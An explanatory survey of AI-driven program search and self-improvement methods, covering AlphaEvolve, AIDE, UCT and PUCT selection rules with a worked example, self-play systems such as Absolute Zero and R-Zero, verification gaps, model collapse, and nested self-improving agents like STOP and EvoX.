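The table $\mathcal{T}$ has 16 × 16 × 16 entries, all 0 or 1, which show which entries of the two matrices are multiplied together to form each entry of the product. Each of the $R$ terms in the sum is one multiplication, so a sum with fewer terms gives a faster method. The list $u_r$ gives the mixture of entries to take from the first matrix, $v_r$ gives the mixture from the second, and $w_r$ gives the places in the answer where the result goes. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every combination of entries from the three lists.

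*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve evolved a program to search for these lists, so the language model did not have to write them down itself. The starting point was a standard algorithm that gradually adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. A program's score depended on the smallest $R$ it reached and on how many of its random starts reached it. Over 15 mutations, the program gained features such as random noise, to help it escape dead ends, and a penalty for entries that were not whole or half numbers. The evaluator rounded every entry to the nearest whole or half number before checking the sum, which rules out a solution that is only approximately right. Anyone can confirm the result by adding up the 48 terms and comparing all 4,096 entries, without knowing how AlphaEvolve found them.

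### Growing a tree of experiments

Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, built a tree search for machine-learning tasks like those on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. Each node of the tree holds a plan, a Python script that carries it out, and the result, which is either a score or an error message. An edge leads from a script to an attempt to improve it. There are three ways to create a node:

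- Drafting writes a new solution from scratch and so starts a new branch at the root.
- Debugging takes a script that crashed, along with its error log, and tries to repair it without changing the approach.
- Improving makes a single change to a working script, such as a different training algorithm, so that any difference in the score is easier to attribute.

*Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) describes how AIDE chooses between drafting, debugging and improving scripts. AIDE starts with five drafts, then decides at random whether to debug or improve. To debug, it picks a random broken script that has no children yet and whose chain of repairs isn't too long. To improve, it always picks the best working script. The prompt contains a summary of earlier attempts and their scores instead of the full history, which would eventually be too long for the model to read.

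OpenAI tested AIDE on MLE-bench, a set of Kaggle competitions. With GPT-4o, AIDE earned a medal in 8.7% of them, OpenHands in 4.4%, and another agent, MLAB, in 0.8%. All three agents used the same model, so the difference in results must come from how they used it, but they differ in too many ways to attribute it to AIDE's tree search alone.

*The AI Scientist-v2*, by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), applies a similar tree to research. The system begins with an idea for a study, compares it with the published literature, and then grows a tree of experiments to investigate it. Like AIDE's nodes, each node contains the plan, the script and any error message, but it also contains the running time, the measurements, the figures, and comments from AI models on the results and figures. A node counts as buggy if the code crashes or if a model that can read images finds a fault in a figure, such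 as a missing legend.

The system expands several nodes in parallel. With a fixed probability, it selects a buggy node; otherwise, a language model chooses the most promising working node based on its measurements, how training went and the quality of its plots. The search has four stages: a simple prototype, tuning, the main experiments and ablations. At the end of each stage, a language model selects one node as the root of the next tree. The system then repeats the selected experiments with different random seeds to report an average and a spread.

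Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the resulting papers to a workshop at ICLR. One, which reported that a proposed training method had brought no significant improvement, received an average reviewer score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance. Passing human review is evidence of quality, but the review came after the search, which relied largely on the opinions of language models. Smith objects that such a judge shares the biases of the model that did the work. The evaluator for matrix multiplication does not have this problem.

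### How UCT and PUCT choose a branch

AIDE tends to work on the best script, which can waste a lot of effort if that script can't be improved further. Game-playing programs face a similar problem when choosing which moves to examine further, and they often solve it by adding a bonus to options they have rarely tried. UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees) and PUCT, which the Go program AlphaGo Zero used, are two formulas for this bonus. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) adapted both to program search in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*.

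Let $S(x)$ be the score of program $x$, let $\mathcal{H}_t$ be the set of all programs evaluated by round $t$, and let $\mathcal{D}_t(x)$ be the descendants of $x$ in that set. The value of a program is the best score found anywhere in its lineage:

$$Q_t(x)=\max_{d\,\in\,\mathcal{D}_t(x)\cup\{x\}}S(d)$$

The Huxley machine also scores a program by its descendants, but it uses their pooled average rather than the maximum. The maximum makes sense when the user needs only one excellent program and doesn't care how many poor ones came before it.

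UCT chooses the program with the highest

$$\mathrm{UCT}_t(x)=Q_t(x)+c_{\text{uct}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N_p(t)+1)}{1+N_x(t)}}$$

where $N_x(t)$ is the number of times the search has expanded $x$, meaning that it used $x$ as a parent, and $N_p(t)$ is the same count for the parent of $x$. The constant $c_{\text{uct}}$ sets the size of the bonus. A program that the search has expanded three times gets half the bonus of an untouched sibling.

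PUCT adds a prior, which is a guess, made before trying a program, about how good a parent it will be:

$$\mathrm{PUCT}_t(x)=Q_t(x)+c_{\text{puct}}\,P_t(x)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+t}}{1+N_x(t)},\qquad P_t(x)=\frac{n_t-r_t(x)}{1+2+\dots+n_t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of rounds so far, $n_t$ is the number of programs in $\mathcal{H}_t$, and $r_t(x)$ is the rank of $x$ by score, counting from 0 for the best. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ again sets the size of the bonus. The prior $P_t(x)$ is largest for the top program and falls linearly with rank, so if two programs have been expanded equally often, the one with the better score gets a larger bonus. The bonus also shrinks faster with each expansion than in UCT. Other things being equal, a program's first three expansions cut its bonus to a quarter.

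The use of PUCT for this purpose comes from TTT-Discover, the system presented in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026). In each step, it chooses eight earlier solutions, no two from the same line of descent, and generates 64 proposals from each. Fifty steps produce 25,600 proposals and cost about $500. Unlike AlphaEvolve and AIDE, TTT-Discover also trains the model between steps on its attempts at this one problem.

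An ablation on a GPU kernel helps separate the effect of search from that of training. The best human-written kernel ran in 1,371 microseconds, and the full system, which combines PUCT search with training, produced one that ran in 1,203. PUCT search without training reached 2,061. Training without reuse of earlier solutions reached 5,274, hardly better than the 5,352 from independent sampling, so training was useful on this problem only in combination with search. But a much simpler search rule, which usually takes the best solution and makes a different choice 10% of the time, reached 1,329 when combined with training. Each number is the best result of a single run on a single problem, so the gap between the two search rules could easily be luck.

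Among later systems, *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that suggests high-level changes, and *HarnessTTT* (2026) trains a model to write the code that directs a second, frozen model. A third, EvoX, evolves the search strategy itself.

### Two families from one greedy rule

OpenEvolve and TTT-Discover look very different, but Gupta and colleagues show that both can grow out of the same simple search procedure (which they call a harness). It always changes the best program so far. In symbols, the parent in round $t$ is

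$$p_t=\arg\max_{x\,\in\,\mathcal{H}_t}S(x)$$

where $\arg\max$ means the program that gives the highest value. The model writes $N$ new versions of this parent, the evaluator scores them, and all of them join the history. After $T$ rounds, the search has used a budget of $B=NT$ proposals.

Four changes turn this greedy rule into OpenEvolve:

1. Instead of always using the best program, the search draws the parent at random from the $K$ best. With $K=1$, this is still the greedy rule.
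2. With probability $\epsilon$, it ignores the top $K$ and draws a parent from the whole history.
3. It makes fewer versions of each parent and runs more rounds. A budget of 1,600 proposals could pay for 100 rounds of 16 or 1,600 rounds of one. Fewer versions per round allow longer chains of improvements but less exploration around each parent.
4. It adds inspirations from a MAP-Elites grid to the prompt, and runs several islands with migration between them.

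We can get to TTT-Discover by keeping the prompt the same and changing the quantity that the search maximises. We replace a program's own score $S(x)$ with the value of its lineage, $Q_t(x)$, add the UCT bonus, and then multiply that bonus by the prior to get PUCT. Finally, we expand several parents in each round instead of one. Setting the bonus to zero does not quite restore the greedy rule, because every ancestor of the best program has the same $Q_t$ as that program, so the search would need another rule to break the tie.

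With this construction, researchers can add one part at a time and measure what it contributes, which they can't do by comparing complete systems. It also fits some systems that Gupta and colleagues did not rebuild. When AIDE improves a script, for instance, it follows the greedy rule with $N=1$, except that it skips scripts that crash. The construction doesn't cover TTT-Discover's training or ShinkaEvolve's choice between language models, or predict how much a part will help. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, no version was reliably best at equal budgets.

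### A worked example

In this example, a search has run for five rounds and made one new program in each. It began with program A and expanded A twice, producing B and C. It then expanded B three times, producing D, E and F, none of which beat B. The last two columns use $c_{\text{puct}}=1$. With $t=5$, $\sqrt{1+t}$ is about 2.449. The priors for the six programs are fractions of $1+2+\dots+6=21$.

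| Program | Parent | Score $S$ | Times expanded $N_x$ | Lineage value $Q$ | Prior $P$ | Bonus | PUCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0.50 | 2 | 0.80 | 2/21 | 0.078 | 0.878 |
| B | A | 0.80 | 3 | 0.80 | 6/21 | 0.175 | 0.975 |
| C | A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 5/21 | 0.583 | 1.283 |
| D | B | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | 4/21 | 0.467 | 1.117 |
| E | B | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 3/21 | 0.350 | 0.950 |
| F | B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 1/21 | 0.117 | 0.517 |

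The greedy rule chooses B because it has the highest score. It keeps choosing B until a new program scores above 0.80, however many attempts fail.

Random exploration with $K=1$ and $\epsilon=0.2$ also chooses B most of the time. It takes B, the best program, in 80% of rounds and draws at random from all six programs, including B, in the other 20%. The chance of choosing B is therefore $0.8+0.2/6$, or about 83%. Each of the others has a chance of about 3%, so the rule is as likely to try F, the worst program, as C, the second best.

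PUCT chooses C. Its bonus is $\frac{5}{21}\times 2.449=0.583$, while B's is $\frac{6}{21}\times\frac{2.449}{4}=0.175$. B has the higher prior, but its three expansions divide its bonus by four, which outweighs its 0.10 lead in value. If C's first child then scored only 0.55, C's bonus would fall by about half and PUCT would choose D next.

UCT with a constant of 1 would choose D straight away, because D's value is 1.83 and C's is 1.75. UCT has no prior to favour C's higher score, and D gets a slightly larger bonus because the search has expanded D's parent more often.

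TTT-Discover's original version of PUCT differs from this one in three ways. A program that already has children takes the score of its best child as its value, regardless of its own score or those of later descendants. Expanding a program counts as a visit to that program and all its ancestors. The bonus is proportional to the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the archive, here 0.40. The original also chooses C, at 0.93, but ranks B fifth, at 0.72, because B's best child scored only 0.65.

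The choice also depends on the constant. The version of PUCT in the table would stay with B if $c_{\text{puct}}$ were below about 0.245. Multiplying all the scores by ten would have the same effect as dividing the constant by ten, so a value that suits one problem may make the search almost greedy on another. TTT-Discover removes this dependence on units by scaling by the range of scores, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept the constant at 1 for all their problems.

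## How does a model improve by self-play, and what limits it?

Unlike most program searches, self-play changes the model itself. A proposer role writes tasks, and a solver role attempts them. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more likely, and the next round starts with the adjusted model. Nobody has to write questions or answers, but the system still needs a way to check which answers are right.

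### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained one model as both proposer and solver of small Python puzzles. Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output. The solver works out one of these from the others, for example by predicting the output or by finding an input that produces it. The proposer writes the program and the input, and Python runs the program on that input to get the output, so the answer is correct even if the model couldn't have worked it out. The system keeps a puzzle only if the program runs without errors, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output when run twice. The process can start from a single program that returns its input unchanged.

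*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of the same model, a Challenger and a Solver, without an outside check on the answers. In each round, the Challenger learns to write maths questions that are difficult for the current Solver, then produces 8,000 of them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. Questions where three to seven of the ten answers match go into the training set. The Solver is then rewarded whenever it gives the most common answer, so if that answer is wrong, it learns the mistake.

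Both proposers have to aim for the right difficulty, because a solver learns little from a task that it always or never solves. Let $s$ be the share of attempts that solve a task. In Absolute Zero, the proposer's reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

R-Zero uses $p$, the share of answers that match the most common one:

$$r=1-2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|$$

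It then subtracts a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch.

| Share solved ($s$) or in agreement ($p$) | Absolute Zero | R-Zero, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Zhao and colleagues' reward is highest for tasks that the solver almost never solves, although they describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. R-Zero's reward peaks when the Solver's answers are evenly split. To justify this, Huang and colleagues cite a lower bound, proportional to $p(1-p)$, on how much the Solver still has to learn from a question. The value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and 0.09 when $p$ is 10% or 90%. In this bound, $p$ is the Solver's success rate, but R-Zero measures only how much the Solver's answers agree. Answers may be evenly split because a question is hard or because it makes no sense.

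### What the first rounds gained

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three coding benchmarks and six maths benchmarks. Versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on average. The 7B model rose from 56.6% to 61.6% in coding and from 23.9% to 39.1% in maths, although its self-play used only Python puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, gained 3.2 points.

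Some of these gains are probably not hard to get by other means. Self-play raised the plain Qwen2.5-7B model's score from 39.8% to 46.8%, and its instruction-tuned version scores 46.7%. Most of the gain also did not depend on training the proposer. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the plain model still reached 45.4%, a gain of 5.6 points compared with 7. *Reproducing absolute zero*, a replication on the forum LessWrong, is consistent with this, since its solver gained about 10 points on held-out problems over 200 epochs while the proposer's reward stayed low until step 180.

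Huang and colleagues tested R-Zero on seven maths benchmarks. Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 42.6% to 49.1% in three rounds (their main results table has 49.9%), and the 8B version gained about 5 points. Two models derived from Llama gained 2 to 3 points. Here, too, an untrained question-setter accounted for some of the improvement, about a third in the 4B model and two-thirds in the 8B model. The 4B model also scored 2.4 points higher when trained with R-Zero and then on human-labelled data than when trained on the labelled data alone.

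### Why R-Zero got worse

R-Zero's 4B model scored 48.1%, 48.4% and 49.1% after its first three rounds, then fell to 46.5% in the fourth. Its labels became less accurate with each round. Huang and colleagues compared the labels for 200 questions from each of the first three rounds with GPT-4o's answers and found that 79%, 69% and 63% were right. A check with Google's Gemini gave 71%, 56%, 49% and 42% over four rounds. Some decline is expected, because the Challenger is supposed to write harder questions. The first-round Solver scored 59% on that round's questions but only 47% on those from the third.

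Wrong labels don't seem to fully explain why performance eventually declines. A model with 0.6 billion parameters performed best in the first round, when 71% of its labels were right, while the model with 4 billion parameters kept improving until only 49% of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that a loss of diversity also contributed.

*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the questions had no proper answer, for instance because conditions were missing or contradictory. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, checked 200 questions from each round, and the share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Huang and colleagues had expected R-Zero's filter to remove ambiguous questions, but it made the problem worse. Only 27.6% of the questions that passed it in the fifth round were valid. This makes sense if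 faulty questions tend to split the Solver's answers, because both the reward and the filter favour questions with split answers.

To test whether invalid questions do harm, Li and colleagues trained one model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with those 507 repaired. The first scored 46.5% and the second 49.9%. They also found that three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares only wording, so it split the most common type into 22 groups and barely penalised it.

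Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, trains the solver to recognise invalid questions before self-play begins. It also compares each new question with eight others and gives the questioner no reward if any is the same kind of problem. If 10% of the other questions are of that kind, the new one passes with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%. If 30% are, the probability falls to 6%. After ten rounds, R-Quest was 5.8 points above the base model and R-Zero was 11.6 points below it. However, GPT-5.6-Sol had supplied the examples of valid and invalid questions, and R-Quest mixes some of them into every later round. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the value of some outside help than for a closed loop's ability to correct itself.

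Label accuracy also fell in *AERO* (2026), where majority votes were right only 35% of the time by the fifth round. But it rose over three rounds in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), which labels questions from an existing pool, so no proposer makes them harder as the model improves.

### The difference from Go

AlphaZero learned Go by playing against earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improved as it did. The rules determine the winner of every game, however strong the players are. R-Zero instead judges answers by the Solver's majority vote, which becomes less reliable as the questions get harder. Absolute Zero is closer to Go, because Python computes the output of a hard puzzle as reliably as that of an easy one. But in Go the task is fixed and winning is the whole aim, whereas Python can't determine whether predicting a program's output is useful practice.

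Several successors add checks or guidance from outside the model. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to long tasks made of subtasks that the environment can check. Its proposer gets no reward for a task whose completion can't be verified. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes an optimisation problem as a formula, a program and a story. The solver sees only the story and must reconstruct the formula and the program, which outside software checks. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses up to five existing examples to steer the Challenger. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a judge.

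*CompassPlay* (2026) estimates whether a proposed task is useful practice. It calculates the direction in which training on the task would move the solver's parameters, and does the same for trusted reference examples. The proposer's reward is based on the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The proposer therefore gets little reward for a hard task if learning it would not help with the reference examples.

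### How a model can learn from its own answers

R-Zero did improve for three rounds without an answer key, which needs an explanation. The usual one is that a model can be better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a quantity that researchers can measure. Let $J(f)$ be the average score of model $f$, and let $f_g$ be the distribution of its answers after a checker $g$ has filtered them. The verification gap is

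$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f)$$

In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model in two roles. If the model then trains on the filtered answers, the next version satisfies

$$J(f_{t+1})-J(f_t)\ \ge\ \mathrm{gap}(f_t,g)-\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error from imperfect imitation of the filtered answers. Song and colleagues also allow the checker to give answers different weights instead of only accepting or rejecting them.

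For example, a model might give 1,000 answers, 300 of them right. If its checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, 270 right and 140 wrong answers pass. About 66% of the accepted answers (270/410) are right, a gap of 36 percentage points over the original 30%. If the model learned to match this set exactly, about 659 of its next 1,000 answers would be right and 341 wrong. The checker would accept 593 of the right answers and 68 of the wrong ones, so about 90% of the new set would be right.

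In general, if a share $p$ of the answers is right and the checker accepts a fraction $a$ of the right answers and $b$ of the wrong ones, the share $p'$ in the accepted set satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{a}{b}\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the example, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If $a=b$, the odds don't change. A checker that accepts half of all answers, for instance, would pass 150 right and 350 wrong ones, so 30% would still be right. If $b$ is larger than $a$, filtering makes the model worse.

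The 90% accuracy in the second round depends on the checker's errors being independent between rounds. In practice, a model probably makes the same mistakes each time. If it always gave the same verdict on the same answer, every answer that passed the first round would pass the second, and accuracy would stay at 66%.

The measured gains run out quickly. Song and colleagues repeated the process with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. A single answer became more likely to be right, but the chance that at least one of many answers was right fell, because the models had lost some rare correct answers along with the wrong ones.

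The gap also depends on the task. For trivia questions it was below one point for every Qwen-2 model tested, presumably because checking an answer requires the same fact as producing it. For small sudoku puzzles, where checking is much easier than solving, only the largest models had a substantial gap. The 72B version of Qwen-2 solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 points. Very small models mostly had no gap even in school maths.

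*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found similar limits in logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. A 4B model taught itself to get better at puzzles with two or three people, but without correct labels it could not progress to puzzles with six to eight. The paper notes that other researchers have improved 1.5B and 3B models, so there is no fixed minimum size.

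Song and colleagues' inequality comes close to a predictive theory for a single round. A researcher can measure the gap before training and estimate how much the model will gain. But this requires questions with known answers, and the researcher has to measure the gap again after every round. The inequality does not give the total gain over many rounds.

### Sharpening and its ceiling

A model cannot create new information about the world by processing what it already contains. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that self-improvement instead makes existing knowledge easier to use. A model's parameters determine how probable each possible response is. Calculating this for one response is easy, but finding the most probable response can be extremely hard. Through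 what they call sharpening, training can shift the model towards responses it already rates highly, so that it produces them straight away.

Formally, let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives response $y$ to question $x$, and let $r(y\mid x)$ be a score that the model assigns to its own response. A sharpened model gives the response with the highest $r$. The main theorems use $r=\log\pi(y\mid x)$, so that the model's favourite response is simply the most probable one. One of the training methods they study has the ideal solution

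$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(y\mid x)/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means stronger sharpening. With $r=\log\pi$ and $\beta=1$, this squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1.

If a model gives the right response to a question 40% of the time and each of twelve wrong responses 5% of the time, squaring these probabilities gives 0.16 for the right response and 0.03 for all the wrong ones together, so the model is now right 84% of the time. If the model instead gave the same wrong response the other 60% of the time, squaring would give 0.16 against 0.36, and accuracy would fall to 31%. Sharpening helps only where the model's most probable responses are good. Experiments by Huang, Block and colleagues suggest that they often are. In many of their combinations of model and task, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled responses beat the usual method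 of picking the most probable word at each step.

Their theorems also assume coverage, meaning that the original model gives good responses enough probability. A simple way to sharpen is to sample many responses, keep the one with the highest $r$ and train on it. Seeing the best response at least once with 95% confidence takes about 300 samples if its probability is 1%, and about three million if its probability is one in a million. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that this method succeeds with sufficient coverage and is about as efficient as possible in the worst case, although a version that adapts the number of samples can do better. They also prove that reinforcement learning can sometimes work without coverage if it deliberately explores unusual responses.

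*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) adds a description of how performance changes over time. It treats the difference between a model's ability to solve and its ability to verify as a kind of potential energy that drives improvement and runs down as the model learns. Performance then approaches a limit exponentially. The general form of such a law is

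$$A_t=A_\infty-(A_\infty-A_0)\,e^{-kt}$$

where $A_0$ is the initial accuracy, $A_\infty$ is the limit and $k$ is the speed of learning. If a model starts at 40%, has a limit of 60% and closes half of the remaining distance in each round, it reaches 50%, 55% and 57.5%.

The paper reports curves of this shape for several models and datasets. It also argues that a small amount of outside data can raise the limit by improving the verifier. A law of this form can account for a plateau like the one Song and colleagues found, but not for R-Zero, where accuracy rose and then fell, because a curve that only approaches its limit never falls. R-Zero also changes its questions every round, and the verifier gets less reliable on the new ones.

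### The limits of a closed loop

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) identifies two main needs for learning without outside contact: an unlimited supply of new interactions and feedback on them. It proposes to meet both with "language games", such as debate. Each game is a set of rules, written as code, for how one or more players exchange text, with a score for each player at the end. The rules would then supply both interactions and feedback, as they do in Go. But someone has to choose the games, and a player can get better at winning a debate without getting better at finding the truth. If the model writes the rules too, it still needs feedback on which rules are good.

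Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, start with the simplest closed loop, in which a new model $R$ learns to imitate the outputs of an old model $Q$. Its expected error is

$$H(Q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R)$$

The first term, the entropy of $Q$, does not depend on the new model. The second measures how much the two models differ and is zero only if they are identical. Perfect training therefore returns the same model, so imitation alone gives no direction for improvement.

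Imperfect training can be worse than useless. Suppose each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of $N$ outputs from the previous one. Let the diversity $V$ be the chance that two random outputs differ. On average,

$$V_{t+1}=\left(1-\frac1N\right)V_t$$

With 100 samples per generation, about 63% of the diversity is gone after 100 generations. Eventually only one output is left, selected at random. This is a simple case of model collapse, in which models degenerate when trained repeatedly on generated data. In the research that Zenil and colleagues review, collapse is a particular danger when each generation's output replaces all earlier data, because rare events disappear first. Keeping the earlier data or correcting the generated data can prevent collapse.

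In principle, even a shrinking share of outside data can be enough to remove a model's original error. In another of their models, each generation takes a fraction $\alpha_t$ from the true distribution and the rest from the previous model. The original error eventually disappears if the fractions add up to infinity, even if they shrink towards zero. With $\alpha_t=1/(t+2)$, only 1% of the original error is left after 99 rounds. With $\alpha_t=1/(t+2)^2$, the fractions shrink too quickly, and half of the error never goes away. This calculation leaves out sampling noise, and controlling that noise requires larger samples as the fractions shrink.

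These results don't rule out sharpening, because keeping only preferred answers is different from imitating all of them. Zenil and colleagues worry that when the same model generates and judges the answers being filtered, a rising score may mean only that the model has become more consistent with itself, which fairly describes R-Zero's later rounds.

### What changes with an outside check

The standard reply to these limits is that many self-improving systems are not closed. A test suite, a proof checker or an experiment can reject an answer that the model gives with high confidence. Zenil and colleagues accept this and cite Go, theorem proving and program optimisation as cases where a model can generate nearly all its own data and still improve. A model with limited computing power can learn from both proof checkers and experiments, although a proof checker only establishes what already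 follows from the rules, while an experiment can reveal something that no calculation would have.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the outside check contributes. They used a loop like Absolute Zero's, in which the solver predicts what a Python program prints. They separately varied whether a program had to run and give the same output twice before it entered the training set, and whether the rewards depended on Python's output or on the model's own answers. The base model got about 14% of the predictions right.

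| Programs in the training set | Solver's reward | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that run and repeat | Matching Python's output | 71% |
| Only those that run and repeat | Agreeing with its other answers | 67% |
| Any readable program | Matching Python's output | below 1% |
| Any readable program | Agreeing with its other answers | below 1% |

Checking the tasks mattered far more than checking the answers. The solver did well with the task check alone, even though it was never told whether an answer was right. Without the task check, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on things like random ordering, which the solver could not learn to predict even with an accurate reward. R-Zero has no such check, and the invalid questions that Li and colleagues found are its equivalent of programs without a definite output.

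Pu and colleagues conclude that stable self-play depends on controlling the tasks, but their second experiment shows an exception. They repeated the tests in a tiny artificial language in which every program has one definite output. Without any check on the tasks, solvers with truthful rewards stayed close to their starting accuracy of 53%, while those rewarded for agreement fell to 38% and 18%. So truthful rewards can prevent collapse if the environment guarantees that every task has an answer.

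Small leaks in the check may also be hard to notice. When Pu and colleagues let through 5% of the failing Python programs, the gap in training between the solver's agreement with itself and its true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44. But accuracy on separate test problems of the same kind did not collapse until they let through 40%.

Even with an outside check, progress can level off. Pu and colleagues' stable runs did so once the proposer ran short of new problems. In *RemoteZero* (2026), which trains a model to interpret satellite images, the gain on the test set shrank to half a point by the sixth round on fixed data. Its experiments with a growing supply of data suggest that the plateau came from the limited data rather than self-evolution itself.

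For tasks such as creative writing, there may be no checker at all. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that in such areas a proposer can't measure how hard its tasks are and tends to propose familiar ones. Zenil and colleagues see a related difficulty for open-ended self-improvement, where the evaluator has to improve along with the system. The rules of Go can stay the same however well the program plays, but a system that does scientific research has to keep devising new experiments, and it needs a way to tell when they are misleading.

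## Can an agent improve the agent that does the improving?

In self-play and most program searches, people write the improvement procedure, and it stays fixed. A nested system tries to improve that procedure too. An inner agent does the tasks, while an outer agent edits the inner agent's code and keeps the changes that raise the inner agent's score. In the strongest version, the outer agent can also edit its own code.

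Researchers have long studied a similar idea called meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Meta-learning uses experience from many tasks to change how a system learns, so that the next task takes less effort to learn. For example, people usually write the rule that adjusts a neural network's parameters during training, but in some meta-learning systems a second network learns this rule. An outer search scores each version of the rule by how well the first network trains with it.

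Nesting makes it easy to confuse a better agent with a better improver. Let $S(A)$ be the score of agent $A$ on its tasks, and let $G(M,A)$ be the expected gain when improver $M$ works on $A$ with a fixed budget. A new agent $A_1$ is better than the old one if $S(A_1)>S(A_0)$. A new improver $M_1$ is better than the old one if

$$G(M_1,A)>G(M_0,A)$$

for the same agent $A$. An agent that has learned to grade maths solutions more accurately has a higher $S$, but it may be no better at editing code. A swap test measures $G$ for both improvers, while a benchmark score measures only $S$.

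### STOP: an improver applied to itself

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) is an early nested system built on a language model. Its improver is a program that takes a scoring function, an existing solution and a language model $L$, and returns a better solution. Since the improver is also a program, it can work on itself:

$$I_t=I_{t-1}(\hat u,\ I_{t-1},\ L)$$

Here $I_0$ is a simple improver written by people, and $\hat u$ scores an improver by how much it improves solutions to ordinary tasks. For example, if the old improver raises the average score of some programs from 0.50 to 0.60, and a new one raises it to 0.65 for the same programs, the new one gets the higher $\hat u$.

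This comes closer to measuring an improver's skill than a coding benchmark does, because the score depends on what the improver does to other programs. The remaining assumption is that a program good at improving ordinary solutions is also good at improving improvers. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* presents this as an intuition. It also selects for gains in a single round, in the hope that they will lead to gains over several rounds.

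### EvoX: changing the search strategy during a search

In systems like OpenEvolve, someone has to choose settings in advance, such as how often to build on one of the best programs. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal et al., 2026) lets a language model rewrite the search strategy during the search. The strategy determines the parent program, the other programs to show the model, and whether to request a small refinement, a structural redesign or an unrestricted change.

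Each strategy runs for a window of $W$ proposals, set to 10% of the budget. If the best score rises by less than a threshold, a language model writes a new strategy. It sees how earlier strategies performed and a summary of the current population of programs, including how widely the scores vary and how long ago the last improvement came. The programs found so far stay in the database. EvoX scores a strategy by

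$$J=\frac{(s_{\text{end}}-s_{\text{start}})\,\log(1+s_{\text{start}})}{\sqrt W}$$

where $s_{\text{start}}$ and $s_{\text{end}}$ are the best scores at the beginning and end of its window. The logarithm gives more credit for gains from a high starting point, where progress is usually harder. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 counts about four times as much as one from 0.1 to 0.2. This is only a rough correction, because each strategy starts with a different set of programs. EvoX therefore also stores a description of the population in which each strategy worked.

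In one example, EvoX was allowed 100 proposals to develop a program that removes noise from a changing signal. It began by choosing parent programs at random and, when progress stopped, switched to refining the best program, which didn't help. The next strategy combined programs with different strengths, such as a smooth output and a short delay, and raised the score by 0.119. Later strategies made larger structural changes, which added 0.056, and then small refinements, which added 0.022. The final score was 34.1% higher than that of a search that chose parents at random throughout.

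Liu and colleagues also started EvoX from four standard strategies on a geometry problem, and each time it did better than the same strategy left unchanged. This is good evidence that changing strategy during a search can help, at least on that problem. But their main experiments do not test whether a strategy from the end of one search beats the original on a new problem. There is little reason to expect that it would, since a strategy that improves good programs may be useless before there are any. EvoX adapts its strategy to the state of a search, which is different from becoming a better improver in general. The model that writes the strategies and the rule for when to replace them also stay fixed.

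### Hyperagents: putting both agents in one program

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on its tasks being similar to its self-edits, since both involve coding. *Hyperagents* (March 2026, revised November) points out that this doesn't work for most other tasks. Getting better at writing poetry doesn't make an agent better at editing its own code. Another agent could be added to improve the improver, but that agent would need an improver too, and so on without end.

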